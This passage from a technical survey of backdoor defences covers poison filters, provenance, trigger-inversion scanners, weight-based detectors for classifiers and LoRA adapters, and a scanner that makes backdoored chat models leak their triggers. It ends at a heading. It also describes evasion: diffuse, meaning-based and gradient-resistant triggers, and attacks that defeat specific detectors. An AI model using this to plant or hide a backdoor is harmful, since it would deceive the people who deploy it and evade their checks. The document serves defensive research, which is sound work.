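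Simpler filters look for odd text, often by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a passage poorly. A trigger made of random characters raises perplexity, but fluent poisoned text may not. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines poison hidden in benchmark questions and in training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. A perplexity filter allowed to wrongly flag up to 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one set of exam questions and none of those with triggers based on meaning. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text.

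A second filter, which flags examples that the model still predicts badly after some training, had a ROC-AUC of 0.029 on one data set and 0.000 on two others. Values this close to 0 mean that it almost always ranked clean examples as more suspicious than poisoned ones. A filter that removed the best-predicted examples would have caught this attack, but the developer would have had to know in advance to use it.

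Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences that work on fine-tuning data in *Phantom Transfer*. Counting unusual words and asking a language model to review each example both caught a conspicuous trigger word. None of the eleven reliably stopped a covert attack in which each example looked harmless, even when the reviewing model had a full description of the attack. However, most of the data sets were entirely poisoned, so the defences that look for outliers had no clean majority to compare the poison with. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against reviewing examples one at a time than against looking for outliers.

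Pretraining data poses the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the poisoned prose that produced Hu and colleagues' most persistent backdoors has no fixed format for a filter to match. A filter can still remove crude poison, such as strings of random characters or imitation chat transcripts, with little computation.

### Records of where the data came from

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it and how it was processed. If the record includes a checksum for each document, the developer can later check whether the document has changed since it was collected. This protects against an insider who changes the stored data, unless the insider can also change the record.

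The record also lets an inspector compare documents by source. A few hundred pages that look harmless individually may look suspicious together if they all come from newly registered websites or mention the same unusual file path. If a source later turns out to be malicious, the developer can identify the models trained on it and retrain them without it. Buyers therefore have a reason to ask suppliers for these records. Aviation authorities have their own requirements for managing training data.

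Using provenance to detect poison automatically is harder. Chen and colleagues rejected an earlier method that judged training data by its effect on the model's accuracy, because it required too much retraining for a deep network and because a backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on the clean examples available to the developer. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the whole data set and audits of the finished model.

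A record of origin also can't show that the text hadn't already been poisoned when the developer collected it. If the record lists only web addresses, the developer could trace poisoned comments like those that Graf and colleagues simulated only to the site's publisher. To trace them to the commenter, the developer would have to record, before extracting the text, which part of the page each passage came from.

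## Reconstructing the trigger from a trained classifier

A buyer without the training data can still run the model and calculate how its output responds to changes in the input. Trigger inversion uses these calculations to search for an input pattern that consistently makes the model misbehave. The search is easiest to set up for a classifier, because it chooses from a fixed list of classes and the buyer can try each one as the attacker's possible target. Besides the model, the buyer needs only some clean inputs with correct labels.

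### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign every picture to a given class. It repeats this for each class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest. An inspector would normally have to alter a large part of each picture to make a clean network classify every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign, but a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor with that target.

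They describe a patch by a pattern d, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1. Applying the patch to a clean picture x produces

x′ = (1 − m)x + md.

The pattern leaves the pixel unchanged where m is 0 and replaces it completely where m is 1. If m is 0.25, a pixel of brightness 100 and a pattern of brightness 255 give 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 255, or about 139. These intermediate values let the inspector improve the patch in many small steps, just as training improves a network's weights.

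For each class t, the inspector looks for the m and d that minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

over the clean pictures. Here f is the network, and the loss is high when the network gives class t a low probability. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises size. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch still moved more than 99% of the pictures into class t.

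The inspector now has one mask size per class and needs to decide whether any is abnormally small. Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 98, 105, 110, 101, 95, 107, 102, 99, 104 and 20. The median is 101.5. The distances from the median are 3.5, 3.5, 8.5, 0.5, 6.5, 5.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 81.5, and their median, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 3.5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives about 5.2, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The last class therefore scores 81.5/5.2, or about 15.7, against a threshold of 2. The next highest score is 1.6, for the mask of 110, and the method would ignore that class anyway because only small masks are suspicious.

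With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last class would score only about 3, because the outlier lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. The MAD resists this as long as most classes are clean. If an attacker planted separate backdoors in five of the ten classes, each with a mask of 20, no class would score above 1. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a network with 43 kinds of traffic sign, the outlier test became unreliable once more than eight had backdoors. The search still found small working patches for all the affected classes, so an inspector could have noticed the backdoors by looking at the patches.

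The main tests used six backdoored networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and their clean versions all scored below 2. Two of the six came from the same clean network, so there were only five clean networks. Finding no false alarms among five networks is compatible with a method that wrongly flags up to 45% of clean networks.

The method flagged the attacker's target class and 23 clean classes in a backdoored network that recognised 1,283 faces. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 classes would fall below the threshold by chance, but none did in the clean version of that network.

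A reconstructed patch doesn't always match the attacker's trigger. In the simpler networks it looked similar to the trigger and appeared in the same place. In one face-recognition network, the attacker's square covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstructed mask had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the picture. The network had learned to respond to a wider range of patterns than the attacker used, and the search found a more compact one.

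### Looking for compromised neurons

Neural Cleanse needs many clean pictures to work well. With only a few, its search can find a small patch that works on those pictures but no others. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reduced the requirement to one picture per class by examining individual neurons before searching for a patch.

Artificial brain stimulation runs the network on a clean picture and records the value of every neuron. It then varies one neuron's value, holding the others in the same layer fixed, and observes how the output changes. In one example, a neuron has the value 20 on an ordinary picture, and raising it to 70 makes the network classify any picture as a car. A neuron becomes a candidate if raising its value increases the output for the same class on every available picture, and does so much more than for any other class. For each of the ten strongest candidates,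 the method searches for a patch that activates the neuron while changing the others in its layer as little as possible. If the patch also makes the network assign other clean pictures to that class, the network probably has a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, far more than earlier studies. For almost every kind of backdoored network, the reconstructed patches worked on at least 90% of pictures. The lowest figure was 77%, for a traffic-sign detector. They also ran Neural Cleanse on the networks they had trained to recognise small photographs and traffic signs, with triggers covering about 6% of the picture. It detected 60% to 78% of these networks with all the training pictures, and 7% to 33% with one picture per class. The comparison slightly favours ABS, because the 95% to 100% reported as its detection rates are the average success rates of its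 patches.

ABS relies on a single neuron being enough to reveal the backdoor. When Liu and colleagues trained networks to spread the backdoor over many neurons, ABS still found it, but had to examine 40 candidate neurons instead of ten. Shen, Liu and colleagues later reported in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) that ABS averaged only 69% accuracy over the first four rounds of the TrojAI contests. In one of the networks it missed, the neuron responsible ranked 134th among the candidates.

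### Networks with many classes

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every class. For the face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, this took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per class. Wang and colleagues cut the time to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and continuing only with the classes most likely to be the backdoor's target.

Computing time grows much faster with the number of classes if the trigger works only on pictures from one source class, as TrojAI's often did, because the inspector has to search every pair of source and target. For 1,283 faces, the roughly 1.6 million searches would take some nine months at the same speed. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not finish checking a TrojAI network with 23 classes in 15 hours, when the contest allowed ten minutes. Stopping early to select a target did not solve the problem, because the true target's patch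 sometimes starts out larger than most and shrinks only later. Accuracy with early selection averaged 58% on the TrojAI training sets.

Shen and colleagues treated the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Each candidate, either a possible target or a pair of source and target, is one machine. A network with 23 classes has 23 targets and 506 pairs, or 529 candidates. Their scanner, K-Arm, gives each candidate two short rounds of searching. It then searches one candidate per round, usually the one whose patch is small and shrinking quickly, but sometimes another at random. Searches for clean classes tend to stall, so the scanner eventually returns to the true target even if the search for it began badly. A preliminary check removes unlikely candidates before the main search.

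Shen and colleagues report that K-Arm's accuracy on more than 4,000 TrojAI networks was 31% better than Neural Cleanse's and 20% better than ABS's. K-Arm also led the contest's public ranking when they submitted the paper. They limited their claim to small triggers and left large patches and image filters for later work.

### Shape in pictures

The mask penalty in Neural Cleanse limits the total area of the reconstructed trigger but not its shape, so the search can return a trigger whose pixels are scattered across the image. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that some reconstructed triggers are scattered and too large, and that using them to remove the backdoor can fail.

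*Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added a penalty on masks made of many separate pieces. Its method, TopoTrigger, counts the pieces with persistent homology, which tracks how regions appear and merge as a threshold changes. A second penalty makes each new search find a patch unlike the earlier ones, giving the inspector several chances to find the real trigger. A single search can easily miss triggers. When Wang and colleagues planted nine for the same class, one run of Neural Cleanse found only one of them.

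TopoTrigger decides whether a network has a backdoor by passing the shape, colour and success rate of the candidate patches to a second network, trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. According to Reese and colleagues, it clearly outperformed earlier published methods on TrojAI's first and fourth rounds, and both penalties contributed to this result. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models. The organisers gave contestants these examples, but a buyer with one unfamiliar model would have to train their own.

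### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. A backdoor might make it label a person as a traffic cone, so the inspector has to consider every pair of classes, where the patch should go, and which boxes it should change. Reese and colleagues report that adapted versions of ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average to scan one detector, while the contest limit was again ten minutes.

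ODSCAN, a scanner that one of the TrojAI teams built for this task, first uses a few clean pictures to select the most likely pairs of source and target classes. It places a patch near objects of the source class and runs the search for a few steps on all the detector's candidate boxes at once. It then continues with only the boxes where confidence in the target class has risen most. The search restricts the patch to a polygon whose corners can move. This restriction suits a detector of physical objects, because sticking a patch on a real object is easier for an attacker than changing the look of a whole street.

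The team reports an accuracy of 0.94 on 594 object detectors, 290 of them backdoored, against 0.61 for six methods adapted from image classifiers. Deciding which detectors were backdoored was difficult because some clean ones also had patches that worked more than half the time, while the patches recovered from backdoored ones often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the detector's confidence in each changed box.

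### Words

A search for a trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't try a word halfway between "film" and "trigger". A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and an inspector could adjust those numbers directly. *LMSanitator* (2023) explains that this usually fails because most lists of numbers don't correspond to any token, so the search either doesn't converge or ends on an embedding that nobody could type as text.

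The PICCOLO method instead represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It also uses matrix multiplication in place of the step that splits text into tokens, so that the inspector can calculate how each probability affects the classifier's answer. The search inserts this mixture of words into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities until the classifier makes the intended mistake.

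The result may still be spread over many words. DBS, a related method, addresses this by gradually lowering a setting called the temperature. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.2 gives the first word more than 0.99. If the temperature were low from the start, the search would settle on a word too early and might never correct the choice.

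PICCOLO picks the words most likely to be in the trigger and checks whether the classifier's internal values depend unusually strongly on the presence of any of them. It doesn't try to recover the whole trigger, which may have any number of words. PICCOLO reports a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them backdoored, from three TrojAI rounds and two attacks whose triggers vary from one sentence to another.

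Later researchers have had less success with PICCOLO. *LMSanitator* found that its search barely converged on backdoors planted in a general language model before the model was adapted to a particular task. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested PICCOLO on classifiers built on the newer Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models, where its scores for recovering triggers ranged from 0 to 6 out of 30. This second test is harsh on PICCOLO, which never aimed to recover triggers exactly, and the paper proposes a rival method. The test also showed that PICCOLO could not search for the trigger "mb", because "mb" was not in its vocabulary.

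Some classifiers take a picture and a question together, and an attacker can require a trigger in both, so that searching only the picture or only the text would find nothing. Reese and colleagues describe a method called TIJO that searches both at once and raised the ROC-AUC on such backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92. For the picture, TIJO searches the values that an earlier network extracts from it, because that network is separate from the one that answers the question.

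### False alarms from natural features

A clean network also has patterns that push pictures towards a class. Liu and colleagues found that adding a small patch resembling antlers made one of their clean networks classify up to 80% of pictures as deer. Most of the deer in its training pictures had antlers, so it had learned to treat antlers as a strong sign of a deer. *Pick your Poison* (2023) similarly shows Neural Cleanse reconstructing a "trigger" that resembles an aeroplane for the class "airplane".

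Natural features can also hide a backdoor. Liu and colleagues backdoored a network so that a yellow rectangle triggered the label "airplane", then ran Neural Cleanse from different random starting points. About 60% of the runs found a pattern close to the rectangle, and the other 40% found one resembling a wing. The wing pattern might not be small enough to make the class an outlier.

Reconstructing the trigger is difficult because, as *Pick your Poison* points out, the search minimises the same loss that attackers minimise to create universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool an ordinary network on most pictures.

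K-Arm tests for symmetry to tell natural features from planted triggers. If two kinds of sign look alike, a small patch should make the classifier label the first as the second, and another small patch should do the reverse. A backdoor normally works in only one direction. An attacker could presumably defeat this test by planting a second backdoor in the opposite direction, or by choosing two classes that already look alike.

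Ex-Ray, which Reese and colleagues also describe, finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between pictures of two classes, also swap the network's answers. It then finds the corresponding set for pictures with and without the reconstructed patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably reflects an ordinary difference between the classes. Adding this check improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

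These checks help less when the inspector knows nothing about the model's history. Liu and colleagues scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public collection. A reconstructed patch made one age classifier put 88% of test faces in the 25 to 32 age group. The corresponding figures for the other 14 age classifiers were between 11% and 57%. The researchers called the model suspicious, or at least faulty, but could not tell which. TrojAI's organisers later studied such natural trojans in more detail.

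### Large, diffuse and meaning-based triggers

Neural Cleanse can detect a trigger only if it is much smaller than the patches that clean classes need. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14, about 19% of the picture, its mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 39% for the network with 1,283 faces and 18% for handwritten digits. They suggest that clean classes need larger patches when a network has more classes, so a larger trigger can still be detected. On small colour photographs, Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected no trigger larger than 6% of the picture.

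An attacker has little reason to keep the trigger small because, as Liu and colleagues note, nobody sees it until the attack, when it may be too late to matter. A photo filter that changes a whole picture's colours can also work as a trigger. The formula with m and d describes such a trigger badly because the filter changes each picture differently. With two such filters, Neural Cleanse detected between 17% and 33% of the backdoored networks, even when it had all the training pictures. ABS did much better by searching for a simple transformation of the picture instead of a patch, but it covers only transformations that a single layer can express.

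Later methods allow more kinds of change. FeatureRE adds constraints on the network's internal values, and Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% for it. UNICORN searches for a mask, a pattern and a transformation of the picture together. The patterns it reconstructed worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack. That figure applies to backdoored networks, so it doesn't measure how often UNICORN would find a working pattern in a clean one.

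A trigger based on meaning, such as the presence of a red car, has no fixed pixels to recover. A search might produce a reddish shape that has some effect, but it would look much like the natural features, such as antlers and wings, that clean networks respond to.

The same problem occurs in text when the trigger is a sentence structure or a literary style. PICCOLO had some success with sentence structure, but *CLIBE* (2024) argues that the result depends heavily on which clean sentences the inspector uses. A phrase typical of the structure sets off the backdoor in only some sentences, and a random sample is unlikely to contain enough of them. A trigger based on style may not have a typical phrase at all.

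An attacker can also make a small trigger hard to find. Backdoored networks usually respond to patterns close to the trigger too, so a search can use gradients to move toward it. An attack called GRASP changes the training so that the response drops sharply when a pattern differs even slightly from the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP evaded gradient-based detectors without making the backdoor less effective.

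### Why open-ended text is different

All these methods rely on the classifier having a short list of possible answers. An inspector can try each class of a ten-class network as the attacker's target and compare the ten results to see which is unusual. A chat model has too many possible outputs for this. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token outputs, and an attacker who wants the model to write insecure code doesn't need it to produce any particular one.

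Mistakes are also hard to define for a chat model. A picture of a stop sign has one correct class, but a request has many acceptable replies, and a user can make an ordinary model produce almost any short sentence by asking it to repeat that sentence. Finding an input that leads to a bad output is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. When TrojAI researchers adapted DBS and four other search methods to chat models, the average ROC-AUC was 0.61. Their own scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger.

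## Looking for signs of a backdoor in the weights

In weight analysis, an inspector searches a model's trained parameters for patterns left by poisoning. The inspector doesn't have to run a model from an untrusted source, or guess the trigger or the target behaviour. But it is hard to know what to look for, because nobody can say in advance which of several million parameters a backdoor will change. Researchers have dealt with this either by training a detector on many example models or by comparing the suspect model with the one it came from.

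### Learning from example models

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the size of a network's weights can reveal a backdoor. A backdoored network might have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. The tests used image classifiers from TrojAI and measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A model's average norm distinguished poisoned models from clean ones no better than chance, but a standard learning algorithm given a separate norm for each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's) classified 64% of unseen models correctly.

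Their main method uses individual weights. It needs a set of clean and poisoned models with the same architecture as the suspect, and it fits the formula

P(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + b.

The terms t₁, t₂ and so on are weights from the suspect model, and the method learns the multipliers w and the constant b from the examples. If all the models started from the same pretrained network, the researchers first subtract that network's weights. They also rescale each tensor so that its weights have a standard deviation of 1. They then keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from poisoned models when used alone, and within those, the 1,000 weights whose individual ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5.

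Choosing 1,000 weights out of millions is risky when there are few example models, because some weights will differ between clean and poisoned models by chance. With ten models of each kind, a weight unrelated to the backdoor has about one chance in 92,000 of being higher in every poisoned model than in every clean one, or lower in every one. In a network with 20 million weights, about 200 such weights would separate the two groups perfectly. With 25 models of each kind, probably none would. This may be one reason Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 example models.

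### Why sorting helps

The neurons within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's output unchanged but moves the weights to new positions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with incoming weights of 0.2 and 0.9. An equivalent network could have 0.9 first and 0.2 second. A classifier that compares the first weight in each network would treat the two networks as different.

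Huster and colleagues solve this by listing each tensor's weights from smallest to largest. Both networks in the example then give 0.2, 0.9. Sorting preserves every value but discards which neurons each weight connects. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that instead use summaries that don't depend on the order of the neurons, such as the average, the largest weight or the singular values.

Sorting helps most when each model starts training from its own random weights. For these networks, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. Networks fine-tuned from a common starting point usually keep their neurons in corresponding positions, so sorting them throws away useful information. In one group of fine-tuned classifiers, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

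The example models also have to resemble the suspect model. Huster and colleagues trained their detector on networks with a checkerboard trigger and tested it on networks with a faint watermark, then did the reverse. With sorting, the ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, so the detector worked on an unfamiliar trigger when everything else stayed the same. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.52 in a TrojAI round where the test models differed more from the examples. A buyer who doesn't know how the supplier trained a model can't be sure which case applies.

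### Subtracting the base model

When a supplier has fine-tuned a public model, the inspector can subtract the original weights from the suspect model's. The difference, usually written ΔW, is exactly what the fine-tuning changed. Most of it will reflect the ordinary task.

A trigger word may show up in the embedding table, which has one row per token, as a row that has moved unusually far. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes an earlier method that divides each row's movement by the logarithm of the word's frequency. A trigger word scored 0.44, while ordinary words scored below 0.1. This check fails if the attacker doesn't change the embedding table, and many common fine-tuning methods don't change it anyway.

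Other blocks of weights don't have a row for each token. For these, the inspector can use a singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part acts as a rule, with the first adding the direction u₁ to the layer's output when the input resembles the pattern v₁. The singular value σ₁ sets the strength of this effect. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response might need only one strong rule. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 would put 80% of the total in the first part, while values of 4, 3 and 3, which are spread more like those of a varied task, would put 40% there.

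### Adapter files

Many people share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the base model unchanged and stores the weight change ΔW as the product of two narrow matrices. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries, but an adapter of rank 16 stores the change to it in 131,072 numbers. The inspector doesn't need to subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones, because the adapter file already contains the difference.

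In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five statistics for each of four blocks in one late layer of each adapter. The statistics were the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the first singular value's share of the total, the evenness of the singular values, and how prominent extreme values were among the weights. For each of three model families, the researchers fitted a classifier to these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. In every family, the classifier labelled all 100 test adapters correctly.

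Each test included 50 clean adapters, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 6% even if the detector flagged none of them. The test adapters used the same two triggers as the training examples, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:". The researchers also assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the detector. The most informative statistic differed between model families, so each new base model needs its own set of labelled adapters.

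A detector may fail even on a larger model in the same family. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) backdoored adapters for a classifier that screens prompts for attacks. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, a single statistic, how much the norm varied between an adapter's blocks, separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-weight version, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the adapter's weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. Only four of the 23 larger adapters were clean, so 0.65 is a rough estimate, but the drop is large.

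On a small Llama model, the same statistic scored 0.56, while the average norm scored 1.00. But the 1.00 comes from only six adapters. A useless statistic would separate them perfectly by chance at least one time in 20, and Lelle tried several statistics. The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Inspectors can allow for this because the adapter's configuration file records its rank.

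### Reading the added behaviour

These detectors return only a score, but comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, known as model diffing, can also suggest what the fine-tuning taught. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model bring up whales when the trigger appeared.

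One method takes the strongest output directions, u₁ to u₄, from the blocks that pass each layer's results onward, and translates each direction into a ranked list of the tokens it makes more likely. The simplest translation assumes that later layers leave the direction unchanged. The best one estimates how those layers transform it, using the trusted base model. A word naming the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

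To score the results, the researchers had to know which word to look for. A real inspector would have to notice "whale" among 16 lists for every layer, many of them full of unrelated words, and then decide whether it was suspicious. The same word would appear if a company had fine-tuned the model for a legitimate purpose, such as answering questions about the sea.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A separate test searched for the trigger instead of the behaviour, and it ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The test had found words that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to, whether or not they activated a backdoor. Without the controls, the test would have seemed to detect backdoors successfully.

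Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text worked as well as comparing their weights for backdoors that weren't designed to evade detection. When the researchers built backdoors that were, each method caught some that the other missed. An inspector with a trusted base model therefore has good reason to use both.

### Reading a trigger word from the weights

Khilar's own method is meant to identify part of the trigger. The test models answered questions about capital cities and normally ignored any wrong answer the user suggested. They agreed with the wrong answer when a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question. Khilar kept the embedding table fixed during fine-tuning, so the moved-row check would have found nothing.

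The method first records what each layer of the trusted base model receives when it reads a given token. Call this list of numbers x for token k. It then measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x‖ over the blocks that read the layer's input.

Here ΔW is the difference in weights between the suspect model and a clean fine-tuned copy of the same base model, and the double bars mean the length of the resulting vector. The calculation does not require running the suspect model.

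Ranking tokens by σ(k) fails because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares every token with its own normal range, calculated from pairs of clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) is the token's average score across the clean pairs and s(k) is its standard deviation. Suppose one token scores 12 against a normal average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 5 against an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has the higher raw score, but its z is 1 and the second's is 6. In a small comparison, this step made the difference between finding the trigger in three models out of three and in none.

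The final rule scans every other layer from 0 to 8, takes each token's highest z, and returns the top token made up of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained harmless decoys such as "Basalt ledger:", so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some opening phrase was special.

Khilar wrote down the rule before the main test and didn't adjust it afterwards. It identified a correct trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Results from a third model family were consistent with this, but Khilar left them out of the count because those models had learned the task poorly. Against an attacker who adapted to the method, the rule recovered a trigger token in 0 of 16 cases.

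The 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 39%. The four phrases for SmolLM2 were new to the whole procedure, while Khilar had already used the two for GPT-2 in experiments that influenced the choice of layers. All the models had fewer than half a billion weights and learned the same artificial task.

The signal also doesn't show where in the model the backdoor operates. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack success rate was still 97%. Knowing the token is still useful, because deleting it from prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% in six earlier test models.

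### Model size and spare capacity

Reese and colleagues report that detection accuracy fell as models grew, with the data set and type of trigger held fixed. A large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, while a small one may need a few conspicuous ones. They caution that larger models also give the detector more features to learn from, so it needs more examples, and that backdoors are easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

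Spare capacity may matter more than size alone. A large network trained on an easy task has many weights it hardly needs, and a backdoor can occupy them without disturbing the rest. Huster and colleagues suggest choosing networks no larger than their task requires, which would make poisoning easier to detect. They haven't tested this as a defence.

Weight analysis is therefore most useful to a buyer with a small model, a trusted copy of its base, and enough computing power to train dozens of similar models, both clean and poisoned. A developer of a compact image classifier could plausibly meet all three conditions. The buyer of a large language model may have the base but probably can't train 50 comparable models. Khilar's method needs only about six clean ones, but nobody has shown that it works on models that large.

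## Scanning and reviewing open-weight language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner for buyers who have a large language model's weights but neither its training data nor the means to train dozens of similar models. The scanner runs the model without training it further and produces a short list of suspected triggers for a reviewer to try. It found most of the backdoors in tests, but the tests covered only two kinds, both triggered by fixed phrases.

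### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins. If a prompt ends just after the token that opens the user's turn, the model writes a user's message itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues used such prompts to get backdoored models to reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger and the target output. In 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

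The scanner gives the model this short prompt 510 times, varying the decoding settings, which control how the next token is picked from the model's probabilities. One run always picks the most likely token. Nine use beam search, which develops several texts at once and keeps the most likely. The other 500 pick tokens at random, with different limits on how unlikely a token may be. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

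These models were unusually likely to repeat the trigger because half of their fine-tuning examples contained it. *Sleeper agents*, a blog post separate from the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with only 10% of the data poisoned. The trigger still appeared in 49 of 122 leaked texts. Training covered about 6,400 examples, about 640 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples all had the same trigger and reply, which may matter more than how well the model memorised any one of them.

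### From leaked text to candidate triggers

The scanner next looks for fragments that recur in the leaked texts. It removes template wording and duplicates, then represents each text by its runs of four to six characters, giving more weight to runs that are rare in the other texts. It groups similar texts and keeps the runs found in at least a third of the texts in the largest group. It joins overlapping runs, so "DEPL" and "EPLO" become "DEPLO". It then cuts the resulting strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, each of which is a candidate trigger.

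It adds each candidate trigger to the start of three open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe the colour of the sky in unusual terms, and measures three effects that real triggers tend to have.

The first effect concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt paid them little attention. The attention loss is

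L_attn = average of A(i, j) over every prompt token i and every candidate token j,

where A(i, j) is the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over several layers. A low value is suspicious.

A trigger also makes the model more certain about what to write. The scanner measures this by the entropy of the probabilities p for the next token, H(p) = −Σ p ln p. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 8, or about 2.08. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is about 0.06. Over S generated tokens, the entropy loss is

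L_ent = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_S) + penalties.

The penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

Finally, a trigger makes the model's normal reply unlikely. Let b₁, …, b_S be the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and V the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Then

L_div = (1 / (S ln V)) × [ln p₁(b₁) + … + ln p_S(b_S)],

where the probabilities are those with the candidate present. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a normal token with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.07 to the average. If the candidate cuts that probability to 0.0001, the contribution falls to −0.89.

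The scanner averages a weighted sum of the three losses over the prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For the backdoor with a fixed output, the weights were 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence. The best candidate in the Mistral experiment was the full trigger followed by the words "Generate a list of". Its total was

0.2 × 0.007 + 0.6 × 0.250 + 0.2 × (−0.184) = 0.115.

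The same string without the trigger's opening bar scored 0.504. Nearly all the difference in score came from entropy. The attention loss was 0.007 for both strings, so it did not help distinguish them.

For the insecure-code backdoor, the researchers changed the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because a trigger that leads to many different programs reduces entropy less. A reviewer who doesn't know the target behaviour would probably have to run the search with both sets of weights.

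### Approximate triggers

Many backdoors also respond to parts of their trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by a garbled question, and it activated the backdoor on every test prompt. In a model with 13 billion weights, the last nine of the trigger's twelve characters activated the backdoor on 96% of prompts.

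The backdoor in the Mistral model required a much more exact trigger. The trigger had seven tokens, and leaving out one cut the attack success rate from 98% to 43% on average. With two or more missing, the backdoor never worked. The scanner still succeeded because the leaked text contained the whole trigger. A backdoor that requires an exact trigger is therefore a problem for the scanner mainly when the model leaks only fragments of that trigger.

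### The final test

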